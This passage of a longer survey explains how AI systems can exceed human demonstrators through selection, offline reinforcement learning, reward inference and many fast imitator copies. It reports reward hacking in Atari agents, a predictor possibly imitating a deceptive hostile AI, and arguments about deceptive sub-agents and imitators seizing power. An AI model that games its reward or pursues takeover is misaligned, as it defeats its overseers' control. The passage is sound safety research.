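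*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) supports this reply with a result about an agent in a world where some situations display a false reward. The agent explores until it has seen every situation, then picks one at random from those with high displayed rewards and stays there. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, its average reward is at most about 0.06 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that maximizes displayed reward could do far worse, because it would choose a corrupt situation if that situation displayed the highest reward.

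Jermyn also argues that selection is too expensive, because picking the best of 1,000 answers takes 1,000 times the computation and narrows the choice by only about ten bits. He suspects that the money would be better spent on a bigger model with more training. Developers can avoid repeating the selection for every query by training a second model to give the selected answers directly. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers used best-of-n in this way. But each round of selection and retraining multiplies the cap on harm, so after three rounds of keeping the best tenth, an action may be a thousand times more likely than it was among the original demonstrators.

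### When the score is wrong

In the cases so far, the score has mostly been accurate, or nearly so, as when a computer checks a proof. For most work, the score is a proxy for quality, often from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Selecting too strongly on such a score makes the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it happens. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its scores "gold" and treated them as the truth. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labeled. The base distribution was a language model trained to imitate human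 demonstrations of how to answer requests. They used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning to raise its answers' proxy scores, and measured how the gold scores changed.

The gold score rose and then fell. These curves were fitted to the gain R, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The last two columns follow from the curves by calculus.

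| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance d at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | R = d(α − βd) | α / (2β) | α² / (4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | R = d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws. At four times that divergence the gain is gone, and beyond it the agent does worse than it would without selection. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and loses all its gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

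The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how selection affected the answers in the experiments. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score well below zero. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes on riddles, and the experiments don't measure its errors about what people want.

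Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance. The best of 100 answers by that proxy would, on average, be 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 2.5 if the answer were chosen by true quality itself. Drawing more answers would still improve the result, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the proxy must make some systematic error on the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and choosing the top scorer from many answers then favors ones far longer than anyone wants.

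Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better results. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a distance that is too far for one method may be fine for another. Penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that other settings might change this.

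They also predicted, but did not test, the effect of fresh feedback. If developers train a new reward model on the agent's latest answers at k points during optimization, and α and β stay the same, the peak should be k times as far out.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve fit these methods too. The paper measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones.

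Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n must eventually get worse as n grows when the reward model has errors of a certain kind. They also proved a limit that applies to every method of selection. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 1/C under the base distribution, and the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers is ε. In the worst case, any method falls short of the best answer by at least

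¼ · √C · ε

With errors of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.025 if the best answer turns up once in 100 draws, and 0.25 if it turns up once in 10,000. A reward model accurate enough to pick out what people do fairly often may be useless for picking out what they rarely do.

The decline, unlike this limit, is avoidable. Huang and colleagues designed a selection method that penalizes an answer in proportion to how much more likely the method makes it. This penalty is more like a quantilizer's cap than a KL limit is. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell with more draws, while the new method's accuracy rose and leveled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly lowers an answer's score by more when the answer is less typical of the model, because the reward model is least reliable on atypical answers.

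How far out the peak lies depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain from selecting is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons people have made, and p is the fraction of the compared answers that are relevant to a given request. The reasoning is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the agent can't do better than pick the best of the answers it knows something about. So the useful distance grows with the logarithm of the data. Five hundred times as many comparisons justify going about 6.2 nats further.

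They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the highest gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of ln(M), and the formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, plain ln(M) fitted about as well. They used a simulated judge and reweighted a fixed set of answers, so nobody yet knows whether the formula holds for human judges and full reinforcement learning.

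### Closeness that costs nothing

If the true quality of an agent's work peaks at some distance from demonstrated behavior, a developer who stops at that distance gives up no performance. A rival who uses the same score and method but goes farther gets a worse product. This undercuts the case against staying close to demonstrators, which assumes that doing so sacrifices performance, and it gives developers a commercial reason to stay that close.

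A developer with an imperfect score loses no performance by stopping at the distance from the demonstrator where performance peaks, but a rival with a better score can go further before its own performance peaks. With a perfect checker there is no peak, so on problems where a computer can verify the answer, each additional nat of divergence from the demonstrator helps, or at least does no harm.

The number of draws at which quality peaks may also be far too high to be safe. If the peak comes at 1,000 draws, an action that demonstrators take once in a million times could happen as often as once in 1,000. These curves would barely show the increase, because they measure only average answer quality.

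But an agent that stops well short of the peak keeps most of the gain. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, an agent at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps three quarters of the gain, whatever α and β are. On their reinforcement learning curve, it keeps 85%. If the peak comes at 1,000 draws, a quarter of its KL divergence corresponds to about 11 draws. A developer who takes 11 draws instead of 1,000 gives up a quarter of the gain, but lowers the cap on the probability of any disastrous action by a factor of about 90.

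## Joining demonstrated steps into better plans

An agent that picks the best of several complete attempts throws away the good parts of the attempts it rejects. If it can judge individual steps, it can keep those parts and join them into a plan that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers call this stitching.

### Two half-good demonstrators

Suppose a job has ten steps, and each step has a fast method that takes one minute and a slow method that takes three. Ana knows the fast methods for steps one to five, and Ben knows them for steps six to ten. Both use the slow methods for the other five steps, so each always takes 20 minutes. Someone who used Ana's methods for the first half and Ben's for the second would take ten minutes.

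Copying, voting and selecting are all poor ways to find this plan. Every recording lasts 20 minutes, so there is no best one to copy. A vote ties at every step. An imitator that copies Ana or Ben at random at each step also averages 20 minutes. It makes all ten fast choices once in 1,024 attempts on average, so best-of-n would need about 7,000 attempts to have a 99.9% chance of finding the plan.

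A learner with a reward signal, in this case the time each step takes, can find the plan by working backward. Someone who has finished step nine needs only one more minute, because Ben's recordings include a one-minute method for step ten. Someone who has finished step eight needs two, and so on back to the start, where the best total is ten. The learner compares 20 methods instead of 1,024 routes. But this works only if Ben has worked from parts in the condition Ana's fast methods leave them in. Otherwise, his recordings don't show how long his methods would take.

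How close the new plan is to demonstrated behavior depends on whether we compare individual steps or whole plans. Measured step by step, it is 0.69 nats per step away from an even mix of Ana and Ben, or 6.9 nats in total. It is infinitely far away when measured as a whole plan, because neither of them ever follows that full sequence of steps.

The same distinction matters for safety. Each step in the joined plan is at most twice as common as it was in the recordings. If all the hidden harm comes from individual steps, the plan does at most twice the demonstrators' average harm, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 0.5. This bound doesn't cover harm that comes from a combination of steps. For example, if one cleaner uses bleach early in the job and another uses ammonia late, a plan that joins the first cleaner's early steps to the second's late steps produces toxic gas. A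 learner that tracks what is already on the floor can detect that no demonstrator used ammonia there after bleach, but one that tracks only the step number can't.

### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning does this backward calculation on recorded data, without any new trials. For each step, the record contains the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. From these, the learner estimates the total reward it would get by taking a given action and then acting as well as it can.

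*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) points out that choosing the action with the highest estimate can work badly where the data are thin. Suppose one action earned an average of 0.8 over 400 trials, and another earned 1.0 in its only trial. The second looks better, but its result may just have been luck. If there are many such actions, some will look excellent by chance, and the learner will prefer them. New trials would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline learner can't run any.

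The usual remedy is pessimism. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) quotes a short statement of the principle by Buckman and colleagues: "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." In practice, the learner subtracts a penalty b that is larger for actions with fewer recordings. Its estimate Q for action a in situation s is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − b(s, a) + the average, over the situations s′ that may follow, of the highest Q(s′, a′)

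where r is the average recorded reward. If the penalty is 1/√n for an action with n recordings, the estimate for the first action falls from 0.8 to 0.75 and the estimate for the second from 1.0 to zero. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) notes that this is the bonus that encourages ordinary reinforcement learners to explore, with its sign flipped.

Other offline methods directly restrict how far the agent's policy can differ from the demonstrators'. Both approaches are forms of distributional conservatism, but researchers adopted them mainly to get better results, since an offline learner's estimates are least reliable where it has the least data.

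### What the data can guarantee

With pessimism, a learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). That policy may be much better than the one that produced the data.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a version of this guarantee for tasks in which the total reward is at most 1. They compare how often the best policy would take each action in each situation with how often that pair appears in the data. The largest of these ratios is C. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove these limits on how far each learner falls short of the best policy:

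| Learner | Shortfall, at most about |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic offline learner | √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N |
| Copier | (C − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N |

S is the number of possible situations, H is the effective length of the task, and N is the number of recorded steps. As N grows, the offline learner's shortfall approaches zero. The first term of the copier's limit doesn't shrink, because more data only make the copier imitate its imperfect demonstrators more exactly.

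For Ana and Ben, C is 2, because each fast method makes up one in ten steps of the best plan but only one in twenty of the recorded steps. With enough recordings, the offline learner should approach 10 minutes, while the copier continues to average 20.

If the best plan needs a move that nobody has recorded, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves that, in the worst case, no other method could do better with the same data. So stitching can greatly improve on demonstrators who each know part of a job, but it can't supply a part that none of them knows.

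### When offline learning beats copying

If the demonstrator is already perfect, offline learning has no general advantage over copying. Both fail in situations missing from the data, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this without further assumptions.

Offline learning can do better than copying, even with expert data, if the task starts from different situations than the recordings did or if only a few moments in the task are critical. For example, a robot can reach toward an object in many ways but has to grasp it carefully. An offline learner can learn from the rewards that many of the approaches are good enough, whereas a copier tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere. This advantage disappears on a cliff path, where any wrong step is fatal.

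Imperfect demonstrations can be more useful than expert ones because they show what happens after a mistake. If the data cover everything the best policy does often, the upper limit on the offline learner's shortfall grows with the square root of the number of steps in the task, while the copier's limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. A task 100 times longer therefore raises the offline learner's limit by a factor of 10 and the copier's by a factor of 100.

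Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with computer scripts as the demonstrators. The noisy data included failed attempts, and each learner had the same amount of data. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Copier, expert data | Offline learner, expert data | Offline learner, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
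| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The offline learner's advantage was much smaller with human demonstrators. Across four tasks, it succeeded more often than the copier at hammering (78% against 71%), less often at opening a door (79% against 86%), and about equally often at handling a pen. Neither learner ever succeeded at the fourth task, moving an object. Without careful tuning, the offline learner often did no better than the copier. These figures compare the two learners with each other, not with the demonstrator, so they are only indirect evidence that a learner can outperform its demonstrator.

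A comparison on seven Atari games is closer to a test of stitching. One method rated each action by how well the demonstrators usually did after it. The full offline learner rated each action by the best continuation it could put together from the data, and it scored much higher. The difference matters when, for example, a side road saves an hour but most drivers who take it miss a later turn. The simpler method learns to avoid the side road, while the full learner takes it and copies the few drivers who made the turn.

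### Inferring the goal from ranked attempts

Offline reinforcement learning needs recorded rewards, which are often missing. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer them from behavior. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes this as asking why an expert acts a certain way rather than how the expert acts. But the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations score nearly as high as possible, so an agent that maximizes it tends to perform near the demonstrator's level.

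An influential way around this came from Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking. A neural network gives each situation a score, and R is the total for a demonstration. Training adjusts the network so that this formula predicts which of two demonstrations, i or j, ranks higher:

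P(j ranks higher than i) = e^R(j) / ( e^R(i) + e^R(j) )

If the faster runs rank higher, the network may learn to score faster runs higher. An agent that maximizes this score can then become faster than any demonstration. It learns through ordinary reinforcement learning with new trials, so the gain comes from behavior outside the demonstrations.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. The demonstrators were mostly agents at early stages of training. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. When novice human players gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games.

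The agent's failures came from wrong guesses about what the ranking meant. In Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Pong, it came to prefer long, close games, though it still did slightly better than the demonstrations. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346 against the best demonstration's 800, but the inferred reward was a poor guide to the real score. The agent had learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that did not appear in the demonstrations.

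A second method, D-REX, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, trained a model to copy the demonstrations, made it act at random some of the time, and assumed that more randomness meant worse performance. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. These figures are for the best of three training runs. In Pong, D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, although the demonstrator had won by an average of 3.7.

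They also prove that an agent will outperform its demonstrators, on average, if

J(best) − J(demonstrators) > e + 2ε / (1 − γ)

where J is the expected total reward, e measures how far the agent's behavior is from the best possible, ε is the largest error in the inferred reward in any situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each step earns at most 1 point and γ is 0.99, so that the highest possible total is 100. An error of 0.01 per step then means the demonstrators must fall short of the best possible total by more than 2 points, even if e is zero. The less room demonstrators leave for improvement, the more accurate the inferred reward has to be. The condition also counts errors in situations that no demonstrator ever reached, where the ranking gives the least information. An agent may still outperform its demonstrators when the condition fails, but nothing guarantees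 it.

### Recent results

Some recent gains still come mainly from recombining demonstrated steps. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated six demonstrators who mixed steps from a fully trained agent and an early version of it in different proportions. Without labels for the individual steps, the researchers trained a model to guess which demonstrator each step came from, which let them sort the steps into two kinds. They then asked an expert a few questions to learn which kind was better. The learner practiced in simulation and was rewarded for taking steps like the better kind.

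When only about a tenth of the steps were good, the learner scored 5,932 on a simulated four-legged robot. The data averaged 1,816, and a learner that simply copied the data scored 1,473. But another imitation method that learned only from the good steps scored 5,542, so most of the improvement came from recovering skill already in the data.

Other systems go beyond the demonstrations through their own trials. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a learner that follows an expert while the expert's example seems useful and otherwise relies on its own experience. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard reinforcement learner that had no demonstrations. This indicates how much a mediocre expert can help, but not how far the learner surpassed that expert.

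In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) took an approach close to the opposite of pessimism. They rewarded an agent both for resembling its demonstrator and for exploring, including where the demonstrator had not gone. On six Atari games, the agent averaged 5.33 times the score of its demonstrator, itself a trained program. An agent rewarded only for exploring averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score, and one rewarded only for resemblance averaged 0.37 times, so almost all of the gain came from exploring beyond the demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that the gain depended partly on the games rewarding novelty. The method helped less with simulated robots.

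The clearest case on a physical robot is from Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. People controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time, so their demonstrations were slow and jerky. The researchers used the demonstrations to estimate how close each situation was to the goal, then rewarded the robot for getting closer instead of training it to copy the movements. When the robot passed through unfamiliar situations between two familiar ones, they interpolated the estimates. After training in simulation, the real arm picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for an arm trained to copy the demonstrations.

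This gain also came from going beyond what was demonstrated. In a related maze test, the operators could use only a tenth of the available acceleration. The learner reached the goal every time, and all its actions were outside the operators' range. A rule that kept it within that range would have forbidden all of them.

The learner kept the operators' goal, and the method works only for tasks with a clear end point. But Li and colleagues mention hardware safety as one reason people demonstrate tasks under such constraints. A robot that learns to move faster than its operators may therefore lose a protection their slowness provided. Engineers could restore it with an explicit speed limit, but they would first have to know which of the operators' habits were for safety.

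## Running many imitators, faster and for longer

A language model that writes faster than any person may still be writing what a person would write, whereas a robot arm that moves faster than its operators ever moved it is doing something they never demonstrated. Developers can also run many copies of an imitator at once, give each a different part of a job, and let them work for as long as the job takes. Each step might be one that some demonstrator would have taken, even though the copies together do more than any one person could.

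How much more depends on the job. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a competent engineer, each 20 times as fast as the original. If the work divides perfectly, they do 20,000 years of engineering in one year. Most work doesn't divide so well. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup from n workers who can share out only a fraction p of the work:

speedup = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/n )

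If p is 90%, the 1,000 copies finish only 9.9 times sooner than one copy would, because only one copy at a time can work on the remaining tenth. Running every copy 20 times as fast speeds up that tenth as well. The job then takes 1/198 of the engineer's time, so a ten-year project takes 18 days, unless it has to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting, which more or faster copies can't speed up. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law on teams of language models, using tasks with varying degrees of dependence between their parts, and found that it predicts how well the teams scale.

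Long deliberation can also raise the demonstrator's level. In the ten-step task, an engineer who never finds the right move at step seven in an afternoon might find it in a year. An imitator that deliberates for the equivalent of a year might too, through a series of ordinary thoughts. But if Byrnes is right that imitators can't copy years of learning, much of that year would be wasted.

### An organization of imitators

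The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen has sketched an organization of this kind. Households take turns at a computer that shows them text, images and video, and they type responses. A program learns to predict what they type. Each household's data is labeled, so an operator can choose which household the program imitates. Copies of the program could then write code, monitor computer networks, earn money and manage other copies. The managing copies could move resources between teams and change who reports to whom, as managers do in a company.

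Cohen wanted to know whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that 7 billion could, since that is about one monitor per person. He thought 1,000 might be enough, and wondered whether even ten could earn the money to keep multiplying. (Wei Dai, another AI safety researcher, objected that accurate imitation would cost more than reward-seeking.)

Speed makes the copies hard to supervise. Cohen's program calls in the people it imitates whenever it estimates that their next choice would teach it a lot. In Cohen and colleagues' travel agency test, the imitator requested help on about 1.5% of steps. At that rate, 1,000 copies working at 20 times human speed would keep about 300 people busy full time, although the rate should fall as the program learns.

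Those people also wouldn't have seen most of what the copies had been doing. Cohen suggested that they could review the last hundred or so actions and rely on good notes. But a faithful imitator of people in that position acts like someone who forgets everything between steps and has to read their own notes. Cohen accepted this and withdrew his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook.

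### Copying a person who has assistants

Paul Christiano's scheme improves the demonstrator by giving a person AI assistants. An AI learns to imitate the person and assistants together, and copies of that AI become the next assistants. Hubinger defines the imitation version, imitative amplification, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering a question with access to M.

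Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure in detail. Suppose the question is which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. One round goes like this:

1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what could go wrong.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers into a verdict.
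3. A second model learns from records of this work to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. It then stands in for the person, who is too expensive to consult every time, and works with the assistants on many more questions.
4. The assistant trains on the resulting questions and answers until it can give directly an answer that the team needed several steps to reach.

In the next round, the improved assistant answers the smaller questions. At first its answers are random, so the person can correctly answer only what people can answer alone. Once the assistant has learned those answers, the person can handle questions one level harder, and so on. If every question splits into five, then after ten levels of splitting the assistant's answer stands in for the work of about 12 million copies of the person. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a similar process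 for supervision. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can oversee one slightly smarter still, up to the limit of the available technology.

Christiano and his coauthors tested the scheme on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, the assistant had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 identical shuffles of 64 items. The program split this into two questions, first where the item would be after half the shuffles, and then where an item in that position would go after the other half. The assistant learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The tests show that this kind of training can be stable. Christiano and his coauthors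 acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can split up real problems.

The last step of each round also weakens the safety case. The assistant learns the team's answers but not how the team reached them, and according to the paper, it may solve the task in a totally different way. So even if the team only takes steps a person might take, the assistant that replaces it may take steps no person would.

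### Whether the work can be divided

The scheme works only if a person coordinating several copies of an assistant does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues consider this a modest requirement. The team can be slow and wasteful, its members can work one after another, and careers and office politics don't distract them. Even a 10% improvement gives the next assistant something to learn.

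Agent teams have had mixed results in recent tests. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams beat a single agent by up to 81% on some tasks. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The teams had a fixed computing budget, and coordination used up part of it.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer beat six automated ways of organizing a team on almost every task, often at less than a tenth of the cost. But on a task with a lot of material to keep track of, which the automated teams also failed, a division of labor designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

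Comparisons at equal cost are stricter than Christiano's scheme requires, since his team only has to beat one copy, however much computing the team uses. They matter more for competitiveness, because a rival could spend the same money on a single agent that thinks for longer. The GPT-5 result is encouraging for imitation in one respect, because the team needed someone who knew how to divide the task, and an imitator of a good manager might be able to do that.

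### Errors that multiply and errors that checks catch

Suppose every question splits into two, a mistake on either half ruins the answer, and combining the halves adds a 1% chance of a new mistake. If the simplest questions also have a 1% error rate, accuracy after d levels is

0.99^(2^d − 1)

That is 53% after six levels and about 1 in 29,000 after ten. Accuracy also fell with each level in Christiano's toy problems, but only slightly.

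Checking can prevent most of this. If five copies vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, accuracy after ten levels rises to 99%. But if a tenth of the mistakes are ones that all the copies make, accuracy can't exceed 36%, however many vote.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that breaks a task into the smallest possible steps, then checks for and corrects errors at each one. The method also treats a badly formatted answer as a sign that the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Without correction, an agent would need an error rate below 1 in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, teams of agents that worked independently, without checks, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while other designs included a step that validated work before passing it on.

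Shared mistakes are harder to fix. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 models in teams of up to 30 agents. When the teams estimated rough quantities, biases common to all of a model's answers made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging the answers reduced the error by only about 6%. On tasks where one correct member is enough, larger teams were 5 to 20 percentage points more likely to include one, but voting captured almost none of that gain. Letting agents revise their answers after seeing their peers' helped considerably, but seeing one peer's answer helped nearly as much as seeing 29.

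These results suggest that a thousand copies of one engineer would be much worse at finding each other's mistakes than a thousand different engineers. Mixing model families improved the estimates, so an organization that imitates many different people should do better. On the other tasks, though, the mixed teams didn't beat their strongest member.

### Asking a predictor for years of work

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues propose a way to get the results of long deliberation without running every step. They suggest showing a model evidence that a researcher has started a project and asking it to predict what the researcher will have produced a year later. To predict this well, the model has to work out what the researcher would discover.

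They expect the method to safely draw out human-level and slightly superhuman work. They put the upper limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope AI at this level could help people make the next, more capable systems safe.

Asking for more than people could produce brings back the danger that Jermyn saw in selecting better and better text from a language model, which is that the most likely author of such text may at some point be a deceptive AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly the work of a computer by 2022, and the same could become true of brilliant research. The model's imitation of a hostile AI can be harmful even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as a person trying to write what a hostile superintelligence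 would write isn't a good source of advice.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly the danger grows. Let a be the probability, by the model's estimate, that a hostile AI already exists and would fake the requested document, and let h be the probability that people would produce it. Then

P(the AI wrote it) = a / (a + h)

If a is 1 in 10,000 and people would produce the document once in 100 cases, the AI is the author about 1% of the time, rising to 99% if people would produce it only once in a million cases. Hubinger and colleagues saw a harmless version of this in a GPT-3.5 model, which finished an article about the future of AI by crediting it to an AI writer.

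To reduce the chance that the model imitates a hostile AI, a user could describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, such as one where a war has set civilization back but safety researchers have survived and kept working. This doesn't help if a hostile AI already exists and is faking the evidence of the war. The user could instead divide the research into many modest requests and run them in parallel. Each result is then more plausible as human work, but every extra request is another chance to get a hostile author.

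The user can't safely use the answers as the starting point for new requests, because a year of research that appears overnight looks even less like human work. This conflicts with Christiano's scheme, which passes answers up from level to level and trains the model on text that an AI helped write. Hubinger and colleagues are mostly pessimistic about combining the two approaches. Their simplest advice is to ask for less, and to stop making requests more ambitious once the answers stop improving, because going further adds risk without benefit.

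Predicting people also lowers performance, because a human manager divides work in ways that suit people, and a model may have different strengths and weaknesses.

Cohen's households should be less vulnerable to a hidden AI author, because the program's data is labeled with who is typing. That protection weakens if the people typing start using AI assistants, as Christiano's scheme requires.

### Whether a thousand copies would seize power

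Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators won't wipe out humanity. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts.

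They then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, two from Eliezer Yudkowsky and one each from Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Hubinger with several coauthors.

| Argument | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: part of the program chooses what to compute in order to predict well, and it seizes the world's resources to predict better. | That part has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the computation, so it has no reason to model such effects. |
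| Christiano: the program may come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and it copies a harmful "mistake" they insert at the right moment. | An explanation that produces the same data without those beings is simpler, so the program should prefer it. |
| Krueger: "do this optimally" is simpler than "do this as a person would", so the program learns to act optimally. | No person has ever taken over the world just to be sure of finishing a task, so human data rule this out. |
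| Branwen: the program concludes that it is in a story about a superintelligence and continues the story. | The story's author is human, and no human can write a plan that would really work. |
| Yudkowsky: imitating people who plan requires an ability to plan, which then pursues its own ends. | Working out a plan is different from carrying it out, and nothing connects this planning to real actions. |
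| Hubinger and coauthors: part of the program has its own goal, and imitates well during training so that training won't change it. | During training, that part only approves the correct imitation. A fixed "yes" would do as well, so training should wear the part away. |

Cohen and Hutter are less sure of the last reply than of the others, because it depends on how engineers design the network. The reply to Branwen assumes that people wrote all the training text. If AI systems wrote some of it, the program could imitate those systems instead of people, which is the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2023.

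All six arguments are about an imitator that goes wrong, but a thousand fast copies could be dangerous even if every one is accurate. People may have failed to take over the world because they didn't want to or because they couldn't, and many conquerors stopped only when they ran out of strength. An imitator copies a person's wishes, but speed and numbers remove many of the person's limits. The historical record is therefore weak evidence that the copies wouldn't seize power. It is better evidence that they wouldn't kill everyone, since that depends on what people want, which the copies share.

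It also matters whether the imitators copy one person or many. Suppose one person in 10,000 would seize power if they could. With 1,000 imitators of one randomly chosen person, the chance of having picked such a person is 1 in 10,000, but if that happened, all the imitators would be on the same side. With imitators of 1,000 different people, the chance that at least one would try to seize power is about 10%, but the others could try to stop it.

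No demonstrator has ever discovered that they are one of a thousand copies, so nobody has recorded how people react. Cohen answered that if the demonstrators are well-adjusted, he doesn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange things get for the copies. He also argued that operators could keep control, because they could easily reward and punish the copies, decide what each one learns and watch everything they do. He compared this to maintaining power over many people, which has been done before. One critic replied that nobody has found a very robust way to do that, and that so much power could corrupt the operators.

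Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the probability of unlikely events, but their proof relies on assumptions that may not hold. They assume that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, which they call infeasible in many real settings. They also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator took it, but people would probably treat a thousand tireless copies differently from one colleague.

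The guarantee also weakens as the number of steps grows. It rules out an event only if the event is extremely unlikely under the demonstrator, and the number of zeros required after the decimal point in that probability grows roughly as the number of steps to the power of two thirds. At 20 times human speed, the 1,000 copies take 20,000 times as many steps as one person, if we count all their actions as one sequence. The guarantee would then require about 740 times as many zeros.

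A developer who wants the historical record to be stronger evidence could copy a real organization, including its size, pace, auditors and mix of people, since people have seen how thousands of similar firms behave. The developer would give up most of the gain from speed, but could still run the copy day and night.

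## What leaving human examples gained in games and driving

A system trained to imitate people still chooses among things a person might do, even if it runs faster or in a thousand copies. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this restriction, and researchers have compared the two approaches on a few tasks. Training without human examples greatly improved play in Go, but in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, it produced an agent that did poorly when playing with people. In driving, the best results so far come from combining the two approaches.

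### Go

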